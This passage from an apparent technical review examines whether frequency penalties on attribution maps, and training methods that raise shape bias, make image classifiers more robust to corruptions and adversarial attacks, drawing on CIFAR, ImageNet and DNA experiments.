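Chan and colleagues tested JaFR on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes, such as cat and ship. They used an 18-layer ResNet and a λ of 0.001. Accuracy on clean images was 93.1% with or without the penalty. Across 19 kinds of image corruption, the penalty reduced the relative corruption error to 95.8, where the ordinary network's error is set at 100.

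Accuracy improved on 14 of the 19 kinds of corruption. It rose from 48.7% to 54.3% under Gaussian noise and from 50.2% to 55.1% under glass blur, which imitates frosted glass. It fell from 75.1% to 73.5% under reduced contrast, though those results varied by about a point between runs. A larger λ moved the gradients further towards low frequencies but gave worse results overall.

The results on CIFAR-100 look better but are harder to interpret. Clean accuracy rose from 72.3% to 74.6%, and accuracy improved on 17 kinds of corruption, including fog and contrast, with gains of about three points each. It fell on two, including impulse noise, which is one of the corruptions with the most high-frequency content. However, the penalised network trained with half the maximum learning rate of the ordinary one (0.1 against 0.2), which could explain part of the overall improvement. On CIFAR-10, both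 networks had the same maximum learning rate.

### Accuracy under attack

JaFR alone gave no protection against a strong attack with 50 gradient steps and ten restarts. It made a large difference when combined with weak adversarial training, which creates each altered training image with a single gradient step. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Training | Clean images | One-step attack | Strong attack |
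|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 16.0 | 0 |
| JaFR | 93.1 | 15.9 | 0 |
| Weak adversarial | 84.8 | 85.1 | 0.01 |
| Weak adversarial and JaFR | 79.9 | 53.1 | 46.3 |
| Weak adversarial and GradAlign | 80.1 | 54.3 | 47.0 |
| Strong adversarial | 79.3 | 54.0 | 49.6 |

The network with weak adversarial training had learned to resist only one-step attacks. Adding JaFR prevented this, and most of the gain remained under AutoAttack, a standard and more demanding set of attacks. On AutoAttack, weak adversarial training with JaFR scored 43.2%, and strong adversarial training scored 46.6%. On a larger dataset, the combination took less than half as long per training step as strong adversarial training.

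Low frequencies probably do not explain the gain, because GradAlign worked about as well, and it penalises disagreement between the gradients at neighbouring points, with no term for frequency. JaFR may have helped mainly by keeping the weak adversarial training from going wrong. It did this less reliably on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. JaFR with weak adversarial training averaged 19.6% accuracy there under strong attack, with a spread of 16 points between runs, while GradAlign reached 46.6% and strong adversarial training 56.8%.

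### The trade-off between high- and low-frequency corruptions

Chan and colleagues also reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, with weak adversarial training throughout, they got these accuracies in per cent:

| Added penalty | Fog | Contrast | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed JaFR | 67.2 | 50.9 | 62.9 | 57.7 |
| None | 63.0 | 44.1 | 69.4 | 64.5 |
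| JaFR | 56.6 | 42.0 | 76.6 | 71.6 |

Moving the gradients towards low frequencies improved accuracy under noise but reduced it under fog and contrast changes. Reversing the penalty, which moved them towards high frequencies, had the opposite effects. This is the best evidence that the penalty changes the kind of information the network uses. The pattern did not fully repeat on CIFAR-100. There, the reversed penalty raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 28.5% to 32.5%, but the runs varied too widely for that gain to be strong evidence.

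*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains an earlier finding that networks trained on noisy or adversarial images coped better with noise but worse with fog and low contrast. Yin and colleagues subtracted each original image from its corrupted version and measured the frequencies of the difference. Fog and contrast changes mostly alter low frequencies, which carry the broad pattern of light and dark. Gaussian noise affects all frequencies equally, but photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the noise is a high-frequency corruption by comparison. A network that depends on low frequencies is therefore less affected by the noise, but fog damages the information it uses.

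They tested this by placing a filter in front of a ResNet-50 and training the network on ImageNet. A low-pass filter keeps low frequencies, and a high-pass filter keeps high ones. The high-pass filter here removed little of the image. The last column shows AutoAugment, a training method that applies a mix of alterations to the images. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Test images | No filter | Low-pass | High-pass | AutoAugment |
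|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 77.3 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 | 56.6 |
| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 58.0 | 44.1 | 54.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 49.0 | 39.8 | 58.0 |

The filters produced the trade-off in both directions, but AutoAugment improved all five results, so a network can avoid the trade-off. Frequency also doesn't predict some results. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog, its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, which carry little of a photograph's energy, but not low ones.

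The trade-off looks even weaker in experiments by Krishnamachari and colleagues with a second frequency penalty, which applies to the share of the gradient's power that falls in unwanted frequency bands. One version favours low frequencies, another favours high ones, and a third spreads sensitivity evenly over all but the very highest. They trained ResNet-50 on 25 ImageNet classes at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels and tested it on mild corruptions. The table gives accuracy in per cent with λ at 0.5.

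| Frequencies favoured | Clean | Defocus blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84.6 | 59.2 | 44.6 | 40.9 |
| Low | 84.4 | 63.4 | 43.5 | 42.4 |
| High | 87.3 | 60.4 | 51.1 | 49.8 |
| All | 88.5 | 65.8 | 59.7 | 53.0 |

Favouring low frequencies lowered accuracy in fog by only one point, and with λ at 1 it improved accuracy on fog, contrast and blur. Spreading the sensitivity evenly did better than either extreme on every test in the table. Part of that advantage probably comes from a better network overall, since clean accuracy also rose by four points. Even so, these results give little reason to suppress high frequencies alone when the goal is robustness to many corruptions. On CIFAR-10, favouring low frequencies reduced clean accuracy from 94.9% to 87.1%, a drop that JaFR avoided by favouring them much less strongly.

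### Smoothness penalties on photographs and DNA

The smoothness penalty of Erion and colleagues discourages high frequencies indirectly, by penalising every difference between neighbouring attributions. They trained a VGG-16 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and chose the λ that gave the smoothest maps while keeping accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's. The penalised network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one under heavy Gaussian noise, but less accurate on clean images (85% compared with 93%). When they allowed accuracy to fall by at most 1%, the gain in robustness was modest.

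Smoothing expected gradients, which are averaged over blends of images, made the network more robust to noise than smoothing plain input gradients under the same rules. A bias towards low frequencies should help most against noise, so the result fits the trade-off, but it doesn't show how the network would perform in fog or whether it had switched to using shape.

Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje penalised high-frequency attributions in networks that read DNA before anyone had tried this on images, in *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*. Their networks take a sequence of about a thousand DNA letters and predict, for instance, whether a certain protein binds to it. Binding depends mainly on motifs, which are short patterns of roughly 6 to 20 letters. A good attribution map should therefore have a few stretches of high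 attribution, each at least six letters long, with little in between.

The penalty takes the Fourier transform of a slightly smoothed gradient map and divides the magnitudes by their total, so that they become shares m_i. It equals

1 − Σ w_i m_i

The weight w_i is 1 for frequencies up to a threshold T, which corresponds to the shortest plausible motif. Above T, the weight is 1/(1 + (i − T)^0.2). If 60% of the total lies below T and 40% lies just above it, where the weight is ½, the penalty is 1 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.2.

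Accuracy on four binding and accessibility tasks rose by only 0.3 to 0.8 points, but the attribution maps improved much more. On simulated sequences with known motifs, the share of attribution on the motifs rose from 22% to 66%. Networks trained from different random starting points also produced more similar maps. Tseng and colleagues measured these effects with a different attribution method from the one in the penalty, which makes it less likely that training only smoothed the gradients.

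They also planted a cue by raising the proportion of the letters G and C throughout the sequences that bind the protein. Networks trained with the penalty relied less on this cue. A network that uses it would give G and C positive attributions and A and T negative ones, so its attribution map would change sign every few letters, which the penalty discourages. The cue resembles a texture because it is a statistic of the whole sequence and has no particular location.

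In a direct comparison on one protein, the smoothness penalty of Erion and colleagues did worse than the Fourier penalty. With λ tuned for each, the prediction loss was 0.268 with the smoothness penalty and 0.262 with the Fourier penalty. The Fourier penalty also placed attribution more precisely on the regions where the protein binds. Tseng and colleagues explain that the edges of every motif add to the smoothness penalty, so a network can reduce it by finding fewer motifs. Weight decay improved predictions more than the Fourier penalty did, but made the attribution maps worse than those of a network with no penalty.

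The DNA results are encouraging because biologists know the minimum length of a motif. Photographs have no equivalent, since an important outline may be one pixel wide and an unimportant texture may repeat only every thirty pixels.

### Whether fewer high frequencies mean more shape

A small calculation shows how a frequency penalty can work against shape. Suppose that a row of eight pixels crosses the edge of a brown cow. One network finds the outline by comparing a pixel just inside the cow with its neighbour outside, and has the gradient (0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0). Another responds to the brightness of three pixels on the body, and has the gradient (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Their Fourier magnitudes, from the lowest frequency to the highest, are:

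| Cue | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 0 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 1.85 | 2 |
| Brightness of the body | 3 | 2.41 | 1 | 0.41 | 1 |

Penalising high-frequency attributions favours the network that ignores the outline. A network could also find the edge by comparing wide areas on either side of it. This would lower the frequencies of its attributions but blur the shape, so details such as an ear or a horn might disappear.

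The penalty also misses coarse textures. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, stripes each 16 pixels wide have a frequency of 7 cycles per image. The low-frequency version of the penalty by Krishnamachari and colleagues starts at about 37 cycles per image, so a network could use a zebra's stripes without being penalised. The penalty would also miss an elephant's hide in close-up, although it might not miss the same hide at a distance.

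CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are 32 pixels wide, so they can hold at most 16 cycles in each direction, which is too few to show much fur. JaFR's results on these datasets are therefore weak evidence about fur or fine grain in full-sized photographs.

Krishnamachari and colleagues tested for a shift towards large-scale structure by cutting CIFAR-10 images into a 2 by 2 grid and shuffling the pieces. The ordinary network kept 70% of its clean accuracy, and the one trained to favour low frequencies kept 50%. They take the larger drop as a sign that the low-frequency network relied more on global structure. But the networks trained to favour middle frequencies or all frequencies kept only 52% and 53%, so the effect isn't specific to low frequencies. Shuffling also disrupts the layout of colours, such as blue sky above green grass, which is a large-scale cue but not the shape of an object. Nobody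 seems to have tested a network trained with either of these frequency penalties on cue-conflict images.

Comparisons between existing networks give mixed support. Krishnamachari and colleagues report that training on stylised images, which raises shape bias, also shifts sensitivity towards lower frequencies. But they also found that a vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, even though transformers tend to have a higher shape bias than ordinary convolutional networks.

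In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured both frequency use and shape bias in 76 networks. They added noise to greyscale, low-contrast photographs, one frequency band at a time, and found how much noise it took to reduce accuracy to 50%. A person's or network's channel consists of the bands where a little noise greatly reduces accuracy. For 14 people, the channel was one octave (a doubling of frequency) wide, from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' channels were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide and extended both above and below the human one.

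Networks with narrower channels had a higher shape bias. Channel width alone accounted for 29% of the variation, and width, centre frequency and sensitivity to noise together accounted for 51%. This is a substantial link between frequency and shape, but the networks closest to people had narrow channels, which need not be centred on low frequencies. The human channel lies mostly above the frequency where the penalty by Krishnamachari and colleagues begins, so pushing a full-sized network towards low frequencies could make it less like a person.

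Such a correlation may not hold in an experiment. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that were trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex and that resist adversarial attacks better than ordinary networks. Across these networks and their controls, robustness had a correlation of 0.98 with reliance on the human channel and 0.87 with reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image. Reliance on the band from 7 to 14 cycles was associated with less robustness, so the relationship was not simply a preference for lower frequencies.

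Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to rely on chosen frequency bands. They altered 30% or 50% of the training images so that waves outside the chosen band kept their strength but lost their positions, which left the object visible only in the chosen band. Training networks to rely on the human channel made them less robust, and the loss was greater when 50% of the images were altered. Training them to rely on low frequencies improved robustness modestly at best, although it shifted their frequency use much further than imitating the brain had. Favouring both bands together also reduced robustness. Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequency use is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations. The same could be true of the narrow channels in networks with a high shape bias, in which case a penalty that made a network use the same frequencies would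 not give it that bias.

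## Whether a stronger shape bias makes classifiers more robust

Most of the evidence on shape bias and robustness comes from researchers who changed the training images and used no attribution penalty. Their results are still relevant to penalties, because if networks that favour shape are no more robust than others, a penalty can't make a classifier more robust just by making it favour shape.

### Training on repainted photographs

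Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks favour texture because texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. They therefore built Stylized-ImageNet by using style transfer to repaint each ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A repainted lemur keeps its outline, but unrelated brushwork replaces the texture of its fur. They had made their cue-conflict test images with a different style-transfer method, so a network couldn't do well on the test just by learning the quirks of one method.

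The repainting removed most of the useful local detail. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary photographs. When it was trained and tested on repainted photographs, the figure was only 10.0%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 92.9% and 79.0%.

Training on the repainted photographs raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network also did better than an ordinary one on noise, low contrast and most of the other distortions that Geirhos and colleagues tried, except blur. Their explanation was that noise, rain and snow disturb a texture more than an outline.

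Their results on ImageNet-C and object detection fit this explanation less well. In the table, corruption error is a percentage of AlexNet's error, so lower is better. The detection score measures how well a network finds objects in PASCAL VOC photographs. The shape-bias figures come from *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, which later tested the same four networks.

| Training images | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Corruption error | Detection score |
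|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| Repainted | 81 | 60.2 | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| Both | about 33 | 74.6 | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary | about 20 | 76.7 | 73.8 | 75.1 |

The network with by far the highest shape bias has the worst corruption error and no advantage in detection. The best detector has an ordinary shape bias, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' suggestion that a more shape-based representation improved detection.

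Low accuracy on clean images accounts for part of the poor corruption score. Going by the later study's figures, the network trained only on repainted images keeps 66% of its clean accuracy when images are corrupted, compared with 63% for the network trained on both repainted and ordinary images and 54% for the ordinary network. By this measure, robustness increases with shape bias. But the networks with more shape bias also trained on more repainted images, and they may cope better with noise and frost because they have seen objects in thousands of painting styles, rather than because they rely on shape.

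### Raising shape bias with ordinary image changes

Networks can learn shape without being trained on paintings. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images that had one label for shape and another for texture. Their cleanest test used Navon figures, large letters built from small copies of another letter. An H made of small Ts has the shape "H" and the texture "T". Both cues are letters, so only their size could make one harder to recognise than the other. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and less training time to do so. The preference for texture therefore seems to come mainly from ImageNet and the usual way of training on it.

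Random cropping is one cause of texture bias. Standard training shows the network a random piece of each photograph, covering 8% to 100% of it, and a small piece may contain a cat's flank but not its outline. When Hermann and colleagues always cropped from the centre, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

They then combined gentler cropping with random changes of colour, blur and noise. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. The "shape class" and "texture class" columns each give the share of all cue-conflict images that the network assigned to that class. All figures are percentages.

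| Training | Shape bias | Shape class | Texture class | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + more frequent changes | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
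| + longer training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

The share of images classified by shape more than tripled, so shape bias did not rise only because the network got worse at recognising texture. Accuracy on sketches also improved by eight points. But nearly six of those points came when colour distortion was added, which raised shape bias only slightly, and the last two steps raised shape bias by another 13.5 points without improving accuracy on sketches. Sketches are black and white, so a network that has learned to rely less on colour should do better on them even if its use of shape doesn't change.

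The same difficulty would arise with corruptions. ImageNet-C includes blur and noise, so a network trained on them would probably improve on that benchmark even if its shape bias stayed at 19.5%.

### Edge maps raise shape bias without the robustness

Separating the two explanations requires raising shape bias without adding variety. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, used edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of the edges in a photograph. Edge maps keep the contours but discard the texture, and they all have the same style.

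The main experiments used 20 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-18. Most networks trained for 75 epochs on altered images, then for another 75 on altered images mixed with ordinary photographs. Besides edge maps and repainted photographs, the researchers tried repainted edge maps, which have painting styles but none of the photograph's texture. They also tried half-and-half blends of a photograph with its repainted edge map. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain differences in performance on corrupted images.

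The table shows how each network classified 100 cue-conflict images, and its average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption.

| Altered training images | Shape class | Texture class | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
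| Photographs blended with repainted edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

Networks trained on edge maps made more shape-based decisions than networks trained on repainted photographs, but their accuracy on corrupted images was slightly lower than that of an ordinarily trained network. Repainting the edge maps raised this accuracy by almost ten points. The most robust network made fewer shape-based decisions than all the others except the ordinarily trained one.

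A second test confirms that the edge-map network depended more on global shape than the ordinary network did. Mummadi and colleagues took photographs that all the networks in the comparison had classified correctly, cut each into a 4 by 4 grid and shuffled the pieces. The ordinary network still classified 67% of the shuffled photographs correctly, compared with 34% for the edge-map network.

The researchers repeated the corruption tests on four other networks: a ResNet-18 with a different kind of normalisation, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2. Training with edge maps never beat ordinary training on average. Accuracy fell most on the altered ResNet-18, from 57.8% to 50.8%, and least on MobileNetV2, from 56.5% to 56.0%. With 200 classes, adding pretraining on edge maps to training on repainted photographs raised the number of shape decisions from 273 to 337 out of 880, but cut accuracy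 on corrupted images from 52.4% to 47.7%.

Mummadi and colleagues conclude that repainting improves robustness because it is a strong form of data augmentation (adding altered copies of images to the training set), and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. Styles taken from other photographs in the same 20 classes worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

Another of their experiments suggests that the augmentation changes how much weight the network gives to features it already has. Normalisation layers use one learned number to stretch each feature map and another to shift it. The researchers froze all the kernels of an ordinary network and retrained only these numbers on images with one kind of corruption. Accuracy rose from 43% to 77% under Gaussian blur, and from 61% to 83% under speckle noise. The network trained on the corruption it was tested on, so this isn't a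 fair test of robustness, but it shows that the ordinary network already had features that survive blur and gave them too little weight. Retraining the same numbers on repainted photographs raised the number of shape decisions from 63 to 130 out of 400.

Hermann and colleagues similarly found that a linear classifier using the last convolutional layer of an ordinary AlexNet could identify the shape class of a cue-conflict image 77.9% of the time and the texture class 65.6% of the time. AlexNet itself usually classifies these images by texture. So a network's decisions can change considerably without the network having to learn shape features from scratch.

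### Replies to the augmentation account

Edge maps may teach the wrong kind of shape. They consist of thin lines, which blur erases and noise covers up, and a network that recognised a cow by its broad build might be much harder to disturb. I think this is the best defence of shape bias, because nothing in the experiment rules it out. But if it is right, a stronger shape bias would not make classifiers more robust in general. Robustness would depend on how a network detects shape, which the shape-bias score can't measure.

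The network trained on edge maps and then repainted photographs was six points less accurate under corruption than the one trained on repainted photographs alone, but this might be because it trained on repainted photographs for only half as many epochs. The comparison with blended images avoids this problem, because that network never trained on repainted photographs. It made fewer shape decisions and was still slightly more robust.

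Relying less on texture does not seem to be enough to make a network robust. The blended-image and edge-map networks chose the texture class about equally often, 13 and 15 times, compared with 39 times for the ordinary network. But the edge-map network's accuracy on corrupted images was 17 points lower than the blended-image network's.

With only 100 test images, a gap such as 22 against 34 shape decisions could partly be chance, but the larger tests show the same pattern. With ResNet-50 and 400 conflict images, blended images gave 102 shape decisions and 78.1% accuracy under corruption, repainted photographs gave 141 and 78.2%, and edge maps gave 164 and 52.2%.

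Augmentation explains the results on corrupted images better than shape bias does. The experiments don't show whether shape bias helps with drawings and other renditions, where texture is missing or misleading and classifiers have fewer other cues to use.

### Forty-eight versions of ResNet-50

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper looked for a general pattern by comparing 48 ResNet-50 networks. All shared the same architecture and were trained only on ImageNet, so only the training method differed. Fifteen were trained adversarially, twelve with various augmentations, ten with improved training recipes, and six with methods that first learn without labels. The rest were the three networks trained on repainted images, one with frozen random kernels, and the original baseline.

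The study measured shape bias, the use of low and high spatial frequencies, and three properties of the frequency channel that Subramanian and colleagues had described. It compared these with accuracy on four groups of tests:

- familiar images, from ImageNet and two variants of it
- degraded or difficult images, from ImageNet-C, a set with ten further corruptions, and ImageNet-A
- "concepts", from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet
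- images under a weak adversarial attack

The table gives rank correlations with shape bias, from a poster for *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*. A value of 1 means the two orderings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. A dash marks a correlation that was not statistically significant.

| Test group | All 48 networks | Adversarially trained | Other networks |
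|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | −0.76 | −0.98 | −0.60 |
| Degraded or difficult images | −0.53 | −0.91 | – |
| Concepts | – | – | 0.41 |
| Adversarial attack | 0.47 | – | – |

Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias has no significant relationship with accuracy on degraded images. The only positive correlation there is with average accuracy on concept tests, where a link is most plausible, but that average includes Stylized-ImageNet. Two of the networks were trained on similarly stylized images and scored about 91% on Stylized-ImageNet, compared with 37% for the baseline.

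Shape bias and robustness are only loosely related in individual networks. A network trained with noise and one trained with two combined augmentations, DeepAugment and AugMix, have shape biases of 51% and 52%, but their accuracies on ImageNet-C are 44.4% and 59.5%. A network trained with a modern recipe has a shape bias of 17%, lower than the baseline's 21%, but scores 50.0% on ImageNet-C against the baseline's 41.1%. It also has the best score on ImageNet-A.

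No other bias predicted all four kinds of accuracy either. Accuracy on degraded images correlated most strongly (0.79) with the ability to classify photographs from their high frequencies alone. Even the best network classified only about 9% of these high-frequency images correctly, and the benefit levelled off quickly, but the result does not support penalties that try to remove high-frequency cues altogether.

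These correlations can't rule out a causal effect of shape bias that other differences between the networks hide. The fifteen adversarially trained networks also resemble one another closely, so they provide less evidence than fifteen independent methods would. And a poor measure of shape bias would weaken any correlation. Kim and colleagues point out that the 16 classes in the cue-conflict test were chosen for an earlier study of degraded images, and that many, such as boat and car, have distinctive outlines but plain metal surfaces. Still, these 48 networks provide little evidence that raising the standard score will improve robustness.

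### Two recent methods that improve both

Lu and colleagues trained networks on images that start out blurred, faint and nearly colourless, and report that these networks resist both corruptions and adversarial attacks better than ordinary ones. The effect on accuracy depends on the schedule. A mild schedule brought shape bias to 70% and raised accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%, while another brought shape bias to 83% but left accuracy about four points below the ordinary network's. Eight other architectures, including transformers, also gained shape bias.

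The shift towards shape depends partly on the order in which blur, contrast and colour change during training, not just on their range. When Lu and colleagues kept the same range but shuffled the order, shape bias was markedly lower than with the developmental order. Grad-CAM maps for cue-conflict images showed that the ordinary network drew on small patches or scattered bits of background, while the developmental network, trained without any penalty on attributions, drew on patches spread over the object.

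The gain in robustness is harder to attribute to shape bias. ImageNet-C includes blur and low contrast, so the developmental network has already trained on some of the test conditions. Training on faint images might also teach a network to ignore weak signals, including the small changes an attacker makes. This could raise both shape bias and robustness without one causing the other.

In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) took shape information from event cameras, whose pixels record only changes in brightness and so respond strongly to moving edges and not at all to uniform surfaces. An existing dataset contains event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor. A ResNet-34 trained on these recordings served as the teacher for a second ResNet-34, which was trained on the ordinary photographs. The second network learned from both the correct labels and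 the teacher's probabilities for each class, a technique known as distillation.

The researchers compared the result with other ways of training the same architecture, including one that used a teacher trained on edge maps. All figures in the table are percentages, and the noise contains only high frequencies.

| Training | Clean images | Shape bias | Greyscale | ImageNet-Sketch | High-frequency noise |
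|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 21.2 | 62.4 | 23.7 | 44.3 |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7 | 37.5 | 64.6 | 28.1 | 57.5 |
| Edge-map teacher | 71.1 | 27.0 | 65.1 | 27.9 | 35.6 |
| Ordinary and repainted images | 72.2 | 42.8 | 62.5 | 30.8 | 61.8 |
| Noisy images | 74.4 | 25.8 | 63.3 | 25.4 | 58.2 |
| Adversarial | 66.0 | 57.2 | 49.5 | 21.3 | 64.5 |

The event-camera teacher improved every measure except clean accuracy. A network with an ordinary photograph-trained teacher had a shape bias of 21.4%, so distillation alone doesn't explain the higher shape bias. In this small group, accuracy under noise tended to rise with shape bias. But training on noisy images protected the network slightly better than the event-camera teacher did, while producing far less shape bias, and the edge-map teacher made the network more vulnerable to noise than ordinary training did. The edge-map result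 fits the idea that fine edges are a fragile form of shape.

The event-camera network kept more of its accuracy than the ordinary network under JPEG compression but less under severe pixelation, and it was also sensitive to changes in contrast and to elastic distortion. Kihara and colleagues attribute this to its dependence on continuous edges, which large square pixels break up.

A stronger baseline reduced the event-camera version's advantage. With 300 epochs and a modern training recipe, the ordinary network reached 75.9% on clean images and the event-camera version 70.8%. The event-camera version was still two points better on sketches and lost less accuracy under high-frequency noise, but its advantage under small adversarial attacks disappeared. When the researchers cut images into a 4 by 4 grid and shuffled the pieces, it scored 37.5% against the baseline's 53.8%. This suggests that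 it relied more on large-scale shape, though shuffling also adds false edges, which could especially hurt an edge-based network.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training raises shape bias without any images designed to teach shape, and it is closely related to an attribution penalty. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. If the change is small, the attacker does best by moving every pixel the full distance in whichever direction raises the loss L, which increases it by about

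ε × Σ_d |∂L/∂x_d|

In the three-pixel cow classifier, whose score has the gradient (0.5, 1.0, 3.0), an attack with ε = 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45, and 0.3 of that comes from the grass pixel. Training on attacked images therefore acts roughly like a penalty on the input gradient, with no mask, though the approximation gets worse as ε grows. This penalty sums the absolute values of the gradients, while RRR sums their squares. Its pressure on a gradient stays constant as the gradient approaches zero, instead of fading as it does with a squared penalty, so it favours sparse maps with many gradients at or near zero.

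The next table, also from *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, shows results for networks trained against increasingly strong attacks. Attack size is on the 255-point pixel scale, and every network was tested against the same attack of size 0.5. The other figures are percentages.

| Attack size in training | Shape bias | Clean images | ImageNet-C | Under attack | ImageNet-Sketch |
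|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 18.4 | 24.1 |
| 0.5 | 37 | 73.7 | 40.1 | 65.1 | 24.7 |
| 1 | 45 | 72.0 | 38.8 | 66.4 | 24.5 |
| 2 | 54 | 69.1 | 37.5 | 65.3 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 62 | 63.9 | 33.7 | 61.2 | 21.9 |
| 8 | 72 | 54.5 | 28.8 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

Accuracy on ImageNet-C falls steadily as shape bias rises, but clean accuracy falls at almost the same rate, so the drop does not mean that shape bias makes networks fragile. Every network in the table keeps 53% or 54% of its clean accuracy on corrupted images, even though shape bias more than triples from the lowest network to the highest.

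Adversarial robustness, the purpose of this training, did improve greatly. Accuracy under attack peaks at a shape bias of 45% and then declines, mainly because the networks trained on strong attacks are worse at classifying clean images. The network trained on attacks of size 8 loses only two points of accuracy when attacked.

The higher shape bias doesn't reflect better recognition of shapes either. In the comparison by Kihara and colleagues, the adversarially trained network had the highest shape bias but the lowest accuracy on sketches. It scored 29.8% on photographs reduced to pure black and white, against 41.4% for the ordinary network, and 4.4% on edge maps, against 10.8%. Its high shape bias may therefore come largely from a weaker response to texture.

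The adversarially trained network may have come to rely more on colour. When Kihara and colleagues rotated the hues of the test photographs, turning reds into greens or blues, it averaged 50.6% accuracy, compared with 61.8% for the ordinary network. Its accuracy also dropped further from its level on the unaltered photographs than that of any other network they tested. They suggest that suppressing fine texture can make a network rely more on the colour cues that remain.
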